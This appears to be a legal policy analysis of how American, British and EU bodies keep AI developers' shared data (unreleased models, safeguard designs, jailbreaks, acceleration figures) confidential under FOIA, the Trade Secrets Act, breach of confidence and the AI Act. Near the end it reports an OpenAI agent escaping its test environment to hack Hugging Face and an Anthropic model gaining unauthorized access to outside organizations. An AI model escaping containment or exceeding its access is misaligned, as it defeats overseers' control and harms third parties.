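Capability scores can be sensitive too, though many are eventually published. Detailed scores can help an attacker, which may be why the UK institute withheld its biology results. Before a launch, competitors could also use scores to judge how good the new product is. By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models and had mainly shared the results within government and with AI companies, according to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

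The test questions also need protection. In 2024 the UK institute had 32 private hacking tasks and 115 private requests for help with crimes, which it prepared in consultation with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. If a developer trained a model on these, the model's later scores would mean little.

An institute's archive can therefore be more dangerous than anything a single developer sent to it. OpenAI and Anthropic each know the weaknesses of their own safeguards, but the UK institute has studied both companies' defenses in detail, and any notes it has kept would let a thief compare the two sets of defenses.

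### What the record leaves out

The table covers material that the institutes or developers have publicly reported as shared. Material marked "Not reported" may still have been shared.

| Data type | US institute | UK institute | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Yes | Yes | US AISI and UK AISI |
| Models with safeguards reduced or removed | Yes | Yes | NIST; OpenAI; Anthropic |
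| Safeguard prototypes and design details | Yes, from Anthropic | Yes, from OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI; Anthropic |
| Internal rules on misuse | Yes, from Anthropic | Yes, from OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI; Anthropic |
| Known vulnerabilities and live classifier scores | Yes, from Anthropic | Yes, from Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Reasoning of safety monitors | Not reported | Yes, from OpenAI | OpenAI |
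| Model weights | Not reported | Not reported | None |
| Training methods | Not reported | Not reported | None |
| Acceleration data | Not reported | Not reported | None |

OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention sharing their training methods in their 2025 posts, which is fairly good evidence that they hadn't shared them. They wrote the posts partly to show how open they had been with the institutes, and mentioning this would have strengthened their case. The UK institute has worked with Anthropic on data poisoning research, which studies what happens when somebody plants harmful examples in a model's training data, but that doesn't mean Anthropic shared its own training methods.

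The silence about weights is harder to interpret, because a sensible company would not advertise that a government computer held a copy of its model. The testing described in public did not require the government to hold a copy, but testing in classified environments, which the US agreements of May 2026 support, might. A model can run on a network cut off from the internet only if its weights are on that network, though the developer or a cloud company could still control the machines. It is not publicly known whether such a test has taken place.

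There is also no itemized account of what Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI has given the US institute. The detailed evidence comes from two developers and a few tests.

The institutes have their own test results, rather than company records, on how well models can do AI research. The 2024 reports included some, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks scores on simplified research tasks. In the Claude report, the US institute suggested that monitoring how people use AI in real software development would help it design better tests and identify where further progress would have real effects. Neither institute has since reported receiving figures on such use from a developer.

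## Which American laws protect the data from disclosure?

The US institute holds developers' secrets mostly under general laws that predate AI testing by decades. The US Freedom of Information Act (US FOIA) of 1966 lets anyone request federal records, but agencies may withhold certain company information. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to reveal such information without legal authority. Both laws apply regardless of what is in the institute's unpublished agreements with developers, although a written promise of secrecy would strengthen a company's position. A law from the 1980s gives joint research extra protection only if the parties have signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA).

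### A request arrives

On 7 March 2025, Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal organization, asked NIST for messages between the AI Safety Institute and members of its consortium, a large group of companies, universities and nonprofits that included OpenAI and Anthropic. The request covered messages from 1 January 2023 to 20 January 2025 that contained terms such as "misinformation" or "harmful bias", along with their attachments and the earlier messages in each chain. It also covered every other document with those terms that the institute had created or possessed.

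The organization was apparently looking for signs that officials had pressed companies to restrict speech, but its search terms could have matched much more. One was "bias" in the same paragraph as "model". Engineers also use "bias" for a type of number inside a neural network, and testers use it for a systematic error in a measurement. The search could therefore have matched a developer's technical description or the institute's working notes on its tests of Claude and o1, which fell within the search dates.

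Requesters do not have to give a reason. (Alliance Defending Freedom explained its purpose because it wanted NIST to waive the fees.) An agency has 20 working days to answer, though many take longer. Its staff search for matching records and review them for exempt material. They must release any non-exempt part that they can reasonably separate from the rest.

If the records include a company's commercial information, NIST normally has to warn the company before releasing them. President Reagan told agencies to set up procedures for this in Executive Order 12600 (Reagan Library, 1987). The Commerce Department's procedure, in eCFR's *Confidential commercial information*, applies when a company has in good faith marked the information as protected, or when officials have reason to think it may be exempt from disclosure.

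The company then has seven working days to object, or ten if the department grants an extension. It must identify each part it wants withheld and explain why the exemption covers it. If it doesn't respond, the department assumes it has no objection. If officials reject the objection, they must give written reasons and wait another seven working days, or ten after an extension, before they release anything. The company can use that time to ask a court to block the release.

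The department can skip the notice if it has already decided to withhold the records. A company's confidentiality markings expire after ten years unless the company justifies a longer period, so it needs to keep track of what it sent and when.

### What Exemption 4 covers

Exemption 4 matters most for developers. It covers trade secrets and a much broader class of confidential business information. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., narrowly defined a trade secret in 1983 as a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device for making goods, produced through innovation or substantial effort. The secret must relate directly to production. In a later case, the same court held that the features and performance of an airbag were not trade secrets because they described the finished product.

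Information that is not a trade secret can still be exempt if it is commercial or financial, the government obtained it from a "person" (which includes a company but not a federal agency), and it is confidential or privileged. A lawyer's advice to the company, for example, would be privileged.

Courts usually accept that information about a business is commercial, but in 2023 the D.C. appeals court tightened this condition by requiring the information to be commercial in itself, not just to have commercial consequences if released. A developer might have trouble meeting this condition for internal rules on misuse, such as those Anthropic gave to government testers in 2025. Such rules resemble corporate compliance programs, and trial courts have disagreed about whether information about those programs is commercial. In 2018 one court accepted that a company had a commercial interest in how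 it ran its program. In 2021 another refused to treat details of Volkswagen's program as commercial because the government had not shown that they were closely connected to things like sales figures.

The Supreme Court settled part of the meaning of "confidential" in a case about groceries. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual stores took in food stamps. Under a test dating from 1974, courts had often asked whether release would cause a company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test by six votes to three, as SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) records. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. (Executive Order 12600 still uses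 the old test to decide which companies get a warning, but the Commerce rule does not.)

This ruling probably changed less for AI testing than for grocers, because AI developers supply their data voluntarily. The D.C. appeals court had protected voluntarily supplied information since 1992, provided that the company did not customarily publish it.

The Supreme Court left open whether the government's assurance of privacy is always necessary. Some judges have assumed that it is, while the federal trial court in Washington treats it as one factor among several. The assurance can be implied, so a memorandum of understanding that promises privacy would be good evidence of one, even if no court would enforce the memorandum as a contract.

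An agency can also defeat a claim of confidentiality by announcing that it will share the information. In a 2021 case, officials had warned applicants that their details might go to other agencies and, in some circumstances, to the media. The court treated the warning as the opposite of an assurance of confidentiality. A requester might make the same argument against the institute, since evaluators from other agencies may take part in its tests, but the argument would be weaker because NIST has not suggested that those evaluators may pass anything to the public.

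### Showing that release would do harm

Since 2016, agencies have been allowed to withhold an exempt record only if they reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. Courts disagree about what this requires under Exemption 4. The trial court in Washington requires officials to explain how release would damage the company's business and so discourage others from sending the government similar information. The federal appeals court in New York also looks for commercial or financial harm to the company. But a trial court in northern California held in 2019 that the loss of privacy is itself the harm, which means the requirement is almost always met.

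In Washington and New York, then, danger to the public is largely beside the point. Suppose the request catches a prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen. To withhold it under Exemption 4, officials would have to argue that release would cost the developer money, perhaps in emergency repairs and lost customers, or would scare companies away from voluntary testing. They would probably win, but it is an odd way to protect people from a pathogen. (If the record endangers national security, officials may be able to classify it and use a different exemption.)

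A requester who is denied the data can appeal within the department and then sue. The judge reviews the denial afresh, and the agency must prove that it may withhold the data. Courts have rejected unsworn company letters as hearsay, so a developer should supply a sworn statement describing, for example, which employees can see the data and what confidentiality agreements they have signed.

### The Trade Secrets Act

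Exemption 4 only permits an agency to withhold information, but the Trade Secrets Act usually requires it to. The Act, a criminal statute (18 U.S.C. § 1905), forbids federal officers and employees from revealing, without legal authority, information they learned on the job about matters including a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or "style of work". Violators face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be removed from their jobs.

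Those words cover most of what a developer would send. For example, "style of work" reasonably describes a table showing how much of its research a company has automated.

The Act is less thorough in the people it covers. It applies to federal officers and employees, a few specified agents, and private-sector employees whom companies lend to agencies under one particular exchange program. It does not list ordinary contractors or visiting testers from the UK institute. It covers a private-sector employee who "is or was" on such an assignment but has no matching phrase for ordinary officials, so it may not cover a government scientist who reveals a secret after resigning.

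If no exemption covers a record, US FOIA authorizes its release and the Trade Secrets Act does not prevent it. The D.C. Circuit appeals court has long held that if Exemption 4 covers a record, the Act forbids release unless another law allows it. But that court was applying the exemption as it stood before *Argus Leader* widened it. Some information may now be exempt but not covered by the Act, in which case officials could choose to publish it. The Ninth Circuit appeals court noted this question in 2022 but declined to answer it.

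The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the Act. They can, however, ask a court to block a planned release that would violate it. The notice rules matter because a company can only do this if it hears about the release beforehand.

### When disclosure takes property

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can count as property. Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides. It objected when Congress allowed the agency to publish some of this data and to use it to assess competitors' products.

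The result depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto sent each batch. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the pesticide statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that applicants marked as trade secrets. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee, so publishing the data from those years, or using it contrary to the guarantee, could be a taking. The company had no such claim for data from before October 1972, when the statute contained no guarantee. It had none for later data either, because by then the law told applicants what the agency might do with their submissions. (The current statute still lets applicants mark their trade secrets, and OpenJurist lists *Monsanto* as the leading case on that provision.)

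The Court also held that the Trade Secrets Act does not by itself guarantee companies confidentiality. An AI developer would therefore need a more specific promise, most likely in its MOU. If the MOU warned that other agencies might use the data, the developer would be in much the same position as Monsanto after 1978.

Even a developer with a good takings claim would get only money, because the Court would not let Monsanto stop the disclosure when it could sue for compensation afterwards. Money is a poor substitute for a secret training method, and the two sides could spend years arguing over what the method was worth. An unauthorized leak by a single official probably would not count as a taking.

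### What a CRADA would add

The US institute already uses CRADAs for some of its work. NIST announced one with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for secure computation, in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. They are studying ways to test AI systems while keeping the models, data or test questions confidential. NIST also asked members of the institute's consortium to sign a CRADA, so some of the messages that Alliance Defending Freedom requested may have been protected this way. But NIST described its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as MOUs, and its May 2026 announcement did not give the legal form of the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

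A CRADA is most useful for protecting information that the company brings. Under the U.S. Code's *Cooperative research and development agreements*, as it stood in August 2026, the government may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from its partner. Officials have no discretion about this, and the ban has no time limit. However, the definition of confidential information is the same as in Exemption 4, so a CRADA cannot make information confidential if the company has already published it.

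Research results get weaker protection. The laboratory's director may withhold them, and exempt them from US FOIA, for up to five years after the work produces them, but only if they would have been confidential had they come from the company. A 2021 amendment, noted in the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade*, allows up to 30 years for information that could reasonably need that long to reach commercialization, with nuclear technology as the statute's example. A jailbreak won't be commercialized, so it's hard to see how the institute could justify the longer period for one.

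| Where the information comes from | Under an MOU | Under a CRADA |
|---|---|---|
| The company brings it | The institute may withhold it if Exemption 4 applies, and the Trade Secrets Act usually forbids release | The institute must keep it confidential, with no time limit |
| Joint research produces it | Exemption 4 applies to parts that come from the company or reveal its information | The institute may withhold it for up to five years, or 30 in special cases |
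| Government testers produce it alone | Exemption 4 may not apply | The institute may withhold it for the same periods if it results from research under the agreement |

CRADAs may not cover all testing, because the law applies to "specified research or development efforts". Jointly designing a new way to attack safeguards would surely qualify. Running a standard set of questions on each new model might look more like inspection, so a developer would want the agreement to describe the testing as research.

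### The invented packet under these rules

A US FOIA request might cover the hypothetical packet described earlier, which consisted of access to an unreleased model without safeguards, a description of a training method, and a table of three figures on acceleration. The company supplied all of it under an MOU and marked it confidential.

US FOIA may not apply to the model itself, because the law covers only records that an agency has created or obtained and controls. If the institute uses a login to reach a model on the developer's computers, it has no copy to release. A file of weights on a government server would probably be a record, but Exemption 4 should protect it, since the developer sells access to the model and guards the file closely. The institute might even be able to keep the model's existence secret. In 2015 a court let the Department of Homeland Security withhold the names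 of companies in a pilot security program because disclosure could have affected them commercially.

The training method is the easiest item to protect. It is a secret process for making a product, which is how the D.C. court defined a trade secret, and a competitor could save a lot of money by copying it. The Trade Secrets Act also lists "processes."

The acceleration figures probably are not trade secrets. In a 2007 case, a court held that the quantity and quality of the ore in a mine did not qualify, and the figures similarly describe a company's resources and output without explaining how it makes anything. They are still commercial information, and they are confidential if the company actually keeps them private. If the chief executive has told an interviewer the first figure, for example that AI writes 90% of the company's research code, NIST would probably have to release it and black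 out the other two.

If an official combined the figures into a single estimate of how much faster the company's research is going, NIST could probably withhold that too. In a case about a similar calculation in 2000, a federal appeals court treated a ratio that the Labor Department had worked out from employers' figures as information from the employers.

The hardest records to classify are those the institute creates itself, such as scores and transcripts from testing a developer's model, or a jailbreak its own staff invented. It is doubtful whether the government "obtained" any of these from the developer.

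The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York decided a closely parallel case, *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Veterans Admin*, in 1969. The Veterans Administration had tested sample hearing aids from manufacturers and used a formula to turn the raw results into a quality score for each model. Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, asked for the results. The judge held that Exemption 4 did not apply, because the manufacturers had supplied only the hearing aids and government staff had produced the data using government equipment. By the same reasoning, Exemption 4 would not cover scores that the institute produces by testing a developer's model.

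The judge weighed the good and harm that release would do, then ordered the agency to release the raw results but let it withhold the formula and the quality scores. Later courts have mostly refused to use this kind of weighing to protect records that no exemption covers.

*Consumers Union* is a trial court's decision, and the dispute became moot before the appeals court ruled. Later cases reached different results. In 2004 an appeals court decided that government inspectors' notes on the weight, color and sugar content of raisins did count as information from the raisin company. In 2023 the D.C. appeals court similarly allowed the Federal Aviation Administration to withhold its own comments because readers could have used them to work out an aircraft manufacturer's information. But in 1999 a court refused to protect a government audit that did more than summarize what outsiders had supplied.

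The institute's best argument comes from the aviation case, which could let it withhold a transcript or a jailbreak that reveals how the developer's safeguards work. The argument is weaker for an attack that a tester wrote in ordinary English without inside information, even though that attack might be the most dangerous thing in the file. Exemption 5, which covers agencies' internal deliberations, would protect a memo recommending that a company delay its launch. But it generally does not protect facts, and the judge in the hearing-aid case counted test scores as facts. A CRADA would protect much of the information these exemptions don't cover for five years.

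### Where the protection stops

US FOIA expressly gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. In practice this applies to committees, since agencies treat a member who writes alone like any other requester. The Trade Secrets Act has no express exception for Congress, whereas the next section of the criminal code, on bank examiners, allows disclosure when a court or a congressional committee orders it. But the Act forbids only disclosures that the law does not authorize, and committees regard their power to investigate as sufficient authority. Once a committee had the data, a member could read the figure for computing power aloud at a hearing, and the Constitution would protect the member from being sued. Congress has already taken an interest in this area. A 2024 House report, cited in Alliance Defending Freedom's request, accused the government of trying to control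 AI to suppress free speech.

Courts can also order the institute to disclose records, such as test results sought by someone suing a developer over harm from a model. Exemption 4 gives the institute no privilege against such an order, though the judge could restrict the material to lawyers and independent experts. A CRADA can protect some information. Midpage's *Hitkansut LLC* (2013) summarizes a case in which a company suing the government sought details of joint research with other firms. The Court of Federal Claims held that the company could not obtain confidential information supplied by a private partner, including information supplied during negotiations before the CRADA was signed, but it found no such privilege for the results of the research.

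US FOIA does not restrict sharing between agencies, and an agency that wants to share data can often find a law authorizing cooperation, which would satisfy the Trade Secrets Act. Each agency that keeps a copy can then receive US FOIA requests for it, and its staff may know little about why the developer considers the material sensitive. When the Veterans Administration invited bids from hearing-aid makers for the 1968 contract year, it warned them that it would no longer control whether the public saw their test data once it had passed the data to other agencies. The executive order on notice applies across the executive branch, so a developer's best precaution is to mark every page, though the markings may not survive copying.

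The largest gap is the lack of protection against officials using the information against the developer. The Trade Secrets Act punishes only disclosure, so it would not stop a Commerce Department official who had read the acceleration table from recommending stricter export controls on the company. Congress wrote a broader ban in another section of the same chapter of the criminal code, under which officials who have unpublished crop information face up to ten years in prison for leaking it or financially speculating on it.

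Insider-trading law and ethics rules would bar an official from profiting personally from the acceleration table, but they would not bar the government from acting on it. The developer could sue for breach of contract if its MOU contained an enforceable limit on how the government could use the data, or seek compensation under *Monsanto* if the government had broken a specific promise. Either claim would depend on wording that neither NIST nor the developers have published.

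## How do British and European Union confidentiality rules compare?

American law punishes officials who reveal a developer's secrets but does little to stop the government from using them against the developer. English law offers some protection against such use, because a person who receives information in confidence may generally use it only for the purpose for which it was shared. Judges made this rule, and Parliament has added no confidentiality rules specific to the UK institute. The EU AI Office, by contrast, has secrecy duties under both a treaty and the AI Act, and it can compel developers to hand over documents and give access to models.

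### An institute without a statute

British ministers created the institute by announcement. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government cited no act of Parliament and promised only that information sharing would be voluntary and "subject to existing privacy and data regulation". The institute is legally part of the Cabinet Office, so a developer with a complaint would have to sue the government.

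The British institute has no statute, so it cannot demand anything and has no secrecy rule of its own. Staff at Britain's tax authority commit a crime if they reveal information that identifies a taxpayer, but no equivalent offense covers the institute's testers.

No statute sets the institute's tasks either. Ministers moved it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 without a new act, and they could give it new work just as easily. The founding paper already described a broad role, including supplying the government with up-to-date information from the frontier of AI and sharing findings with regulators, companies and other countries where appropriate. A developer who had read this would struggle to argue that it never expected another department to see its test results.

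(A founding statute would not necessarily make the institute more open. When Parliament set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds risky science, in 2022, it exempted the agency from the UK Freedom of Information Act, or UK FOIA. The AI institute has no such exemption.)

### Breach of confidence

The test courts usually apply for breach of confidence comes from a 1969 dispute about a moped engine. Marco Coco had shared his design with a manufacturer, which broke off talks and built its own engine. The judge held that a claim succeeds only if the information was confidential, the recipient received it in circumstances that imposed a duty of confidence, and the recipient used it without permission, normally to the owner's detriment. Coco's evidence was too vague to win him an injunction.

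The duty of confidence does not depend on a contract. If a developer shares safeguard designs under an unenforceable MOU, the MOU can still show that both sides understood the designs to be secret. Contractors and visiting researchers have the same duty if they know, or ought to know, that the information is confidential. This improves on the US Trade Secrets Act, which does not list ordinary contractors.

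In the UK, a public body that receives confidential information through a legal power or in carrying out a public duty generally may not use it for other purposes. The UK Supreme Court applied this principle to the tax authority in 2016. A senior official had briefed two journalists from *The Times*, off the record, about Ingenious Media, a company that promoted film investment schemes, and the Court ruled that the briefing was unlawful.

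This could help a developer if, for example, trade officials used its acceleration figures to design restrictions on the company. Much would depend on what the institute had said the figures were for. If the purpose stated in the MOU was to inform British AI policy, the developer would probably lose.

A court could award damages, but in an ordinary civil claim the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 usually prevents it from ordering the government to stop the breach. The developer could instead seek a declaration of its rights, or apply for judicial review, where injunctions against ministers are possible. A public-interest defense might protect a tester who revealed that a company was concealing a dangerous flaw.

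### Requests for the institute's records

Anyone can ask the institute for records under the UK Freedom of Information Act, and officials normally have 20 working days to answer. The Act's main exemptions for company secrets differ from each other in how they treat the public interest.

Section 41 applies if the institute obtained the information from someone else and releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which somebody could successfully sue. This exemption is *absolute*, so officials do not carry out the separate public-interest test that UK FOIA usually requires. The public interest still matters because it is a defense to breach of confidence, but the default is to keep the information secret unless there is a good reason to release it.

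Section 43 covers trade secrets, as well as information whose release would be likely to harm anyone's commercial interests. Section 24 covers information that has to stay secret to safeguard national security. Both exemptions are *qualified*, which means that officials must release the information anyway unless the public interest in withholding it is greater. A minister can sign a certificate that section 24 applies. A requester can challenge the certificate in a tribunal, and even a valid one does not settle where the public interest lies. (The American exemption for company information has no public-interest test at all.)

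Section 41, much like American law, does not cover information that the institute produces itself. In 2006 a tribunal held that Derry City Council, which owned an airport, had not "obtained" its agreement with Ryanair from the airline, because the two had negotiated it together. The tribunal then found that the public interest favored disclosure. By the same reasoning, section 41 would probably not protect the text of the institute's MOUs, so ministers who wanted to keep one secret would have to rely on section 43 or 24 and argue that the public interest favored secrecy.

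Test scores and transcripts are in the same position, but British officials have better grounds than American ones for withholding a dangerous transcript. They can use section 24, or section 38, which covers information likely to endanger health or safety. Both require a public-interest test, but withholding instructions for growing a pathogen would surely pass it, and officials would not have to argue that publishing them might cost a company money.

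In Britain, a developer has weaker rights to object to the release of its information than in the United States. The government's code of practice encourages officials to consult companies before releasing their information, but companies have no guaranteed notice period like the one in the US Commerce Department's rules. Only the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, who enforces UK FOIA. A developer that wanted to prevent a release would have to go to court, which it could do only if it learned of the request in time.

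### When a leak is a crime

The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for current and former officials, and for government contractors, to make damaging disclosures about matters such as defense and international relations. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Act does not list company secrets, but it does cover information whose release leads to crimes or would be likely to. A working jailbreak that helps people plan cyberattacks might well fit that description, although no prosecutor is publicly known to have tried this argument.

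The National Security Act 2023 makes it a separate offense to obtain or disclose a trade secret without authority, if this is done on behalf of a foreign power or to benefit one. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison. The offense could cover a tester who gave a developer's training method to a foreign intelligence service, but it would not cover one who described the method to a friend at a London competitor.

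Bribery law would apply if the friend paid. Otherwise, prosecutors might try misconduct in public office, a common-law offense that requires a serious abuse of the public's trust. A bill introduced in 2025 proposed replacing it with statutory offenses. If the leak was not serious enough for that charge, the tester would face dismissal and perhaps a lawsuit. An American official could go to prison for a year for the same leak.

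### The European duty of secrecy

Under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, EU officials may not disclose information covered by professional secrecy, even after they leave their jobs. The article specifically mentions information about companies, their business relations and their costs. EU judges have applied the article where few people know the information, its release could seriously harm someone, and that person's interest deserves protection.

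Article 78 of the EU's AI Act is more detailed than the British rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act must respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and using their powers. They must also have adequate cybersecurity and delete data as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. The published information about the American and British agreements includes no rule on deletion.

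Article 78 does not expressly forbid the Commission to use the data for other purposes, whereas the EU's competition rules and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, do contain such a ban. The deletion rule implies some limit, since the Commission should already have deleted anything useful only for another purpose. But the confidentiality duty falls on the Commission as a whole, which also runs industrial policy and promotes European AI companies. A developer might therefore worry more about what Commission staff outside the safety team could learn than about a leak to the press.

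The article does not set a penalty for a leak either. The EU can discipline its staff, national criminal law may apply if the EU lifts an official's immunity, and the injured party can claim damages from the EU. In the 1970s Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, secretly gave the Commission evidence of the company's anticompetitive practices. The company identified him from copies of documents that the Commission later gave it, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In 1985 the European Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half his losses. It ruled that the duty of secrecy also covers information that people supply voluntarily if they ask for confidentiality.

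Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticized Article 78 for the opposite reason, arguing that it creates an imbalance that weakens regulators' scrutiny of companies. The analysis relies partly on a phrase about not hindering enforcement that does not appear in Article 78, though Article 78 does require authorities to protect effective inspections and investigations, among other interests.

### Public access to EU documents

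Under Regulation 1049/2001, EU citizens and residents can request documents held by EU institutions, including those that companies sent. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security, defense or international relations, even if disclosure would serve the public interest. It must also refuse if release would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

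EU courts presume that releasing competition files would harm the investigation and the companies involved, so the European Commission can refuse requests for them without justifying its refusal for each document. The courts have not extended this presumption to medicines. In 2020 the Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release most of a clinical study report. The drug's maker, PTC Therapeutics, had objected but had not shown specifically how releasing each passage would harm it.

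A developer's reports to the AI Office resemble both kinds of document. The developer submits them routinely, like studies of a new drug, but the Office may use them to prove that the developer broke the law. A developer that wants protection should not count on the presumption, and should explain how disclosing each passage could cause harm.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission request a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of the request, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. These conditions should prevent it from requesting a company's files without a specific purpose.

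If the documents are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, which are dangers of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate the model.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, access to a model may include its weights, the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing. Nobody has reported either of the other two institutes receiving access like this.

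Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months and assess the expert's security arrangements. The expert must comply with Article 339, and the developer can object if it doubts the expert's independence.

Under the same regulation, a developer that the Commission accuses of breaking the Act has a right to see the evidence. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, including documents from other companies. If Anthropic's safeguard designs were in the file of a case against OpenAI, OpenAI's outside counsel could read them but could not describe them to OpenAI. Counsel would also have to tell the Commission if they took a job at OpenAI within three years of the investigation's end. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold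 a particularly sensitive document. A company that supplied its documents voluntarily is treated as having agreed to this access.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients.

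After incidents that summer, the Office had something more specific to ask about. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

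By October the Office had sent both companies requests about the incidents. It had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had since asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, what the companies had changed in response, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

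The Commission had not announced a compulsory evaluation or a fine by then. According to Uuk, campaigners and researchers called for enforcement to go beyond information requests in an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the leaders of the member states. They complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify companies' claims, such as those about computing power.

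Developers' employees can also send the Office information. It has opened a confidential channel for reporting possible violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office may therefore hold a developer's secrets without the developer's knowledge.

### What developers send under the Code of Practice

Developers do most of their regular reporting under the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which they sign voluntarily and which gives them an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other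 way.

Signatories with the most advanced models first send the Office a safety framework, which describes how they assess and reduce systemic risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires that the Office receive it without redactions within five business days of its confirmation. Competitors would like to see the framework's estimates of when the company will build a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any it already has.

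The second document is a Model Report, due by the time a model goes on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to finish. The contents, as listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, include:

- a high-level description of the model's architecture, training method and data;
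- the results of tests for dangerous abilities, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the safeguards and their limitations, along with the measures that protect the model from theft;
- how the company has used the model, including in developing other models;
- the techniques it plans to use over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems.

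The company must also report developments that materially change the risks, such as a new architecture that uses computing power much more efficiently. It normally updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It may redact only what national security law requires, so the US government could presumably prevent the EU from seeing a passage by classifying it.

Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. If a model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of its weights, the company must send an initial report within five days. It has two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption. Article 78 covers all of this material.

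The Model Report would be valuable to a thief because it puts a company's methods, weaknesses and plans in one place. But it is mostly description, and the samples of test outputs it includes are far less than what OpenAI gave the UK institute in 2025.

### The three bodies side by side

| | US institute | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Trade Secrets Act; unpublished agreements | Breach of confidence; unpublished agreements | Article 78 of the AI Act; Article 339 of the EU treaty |
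| Power to compel | None | None | Documents, information and model access, with fines |
| Limits on use | Few, unless an agreement sets them | Generally the purpose for which the developer supplied the data | Deletion when the purpose ends; no express ban on other uses |
| Onward sharing | Other agencies, if the law authorizes it | Other departments, if it fits the original purpose | National authorities, appointed experts and, in a case, another company's outside lawyers |
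| Penalty for a leak | Up to a year in prison, a fine, and loss of job | Dismissal and a civil claim; prison for certain kinds of leak | Discipline and damages; national criminal law may apply |
| Public access to company secrets | Exempt, with no public-interest test | Absolute exemption for confidences; public-interest test for commercial harm and national security | Refused unless there is an overriding public interest; no such test for public security |

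### The quarterly table

The table in the invented packet gave the share of a company's research code that AI wrote (90%), the pace of its algorithmic gains (1.8 times the previous year's) and the share of its computing power used for automated research (35%).

If the company sent the table to the UK institute, section 41 of UK FOIA should protect the figures as long as they were secret. An official's estimate of the overall speedup would be the institute's own work, though section 41 might still apply if readers could work out the company's figures from it. An official who told a competitor about the 35% would breach confidence but probably not commit a crime.

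Under the Code, the EU AI Office might never receive the table. A developer could meet the requirement to describe its use of AI in development by writing that its models produce most of its research code and run many of its experiments. The figure of 1.8 comes closest to something the Code requires, particularly if a new architecture caused the gains, but nothing on the list requires developers to report the share of computing power that goes to automated research. Reports are also tied to models rather than to fixed dates, so a company that used its best model only internally might have no new Model Report to send.

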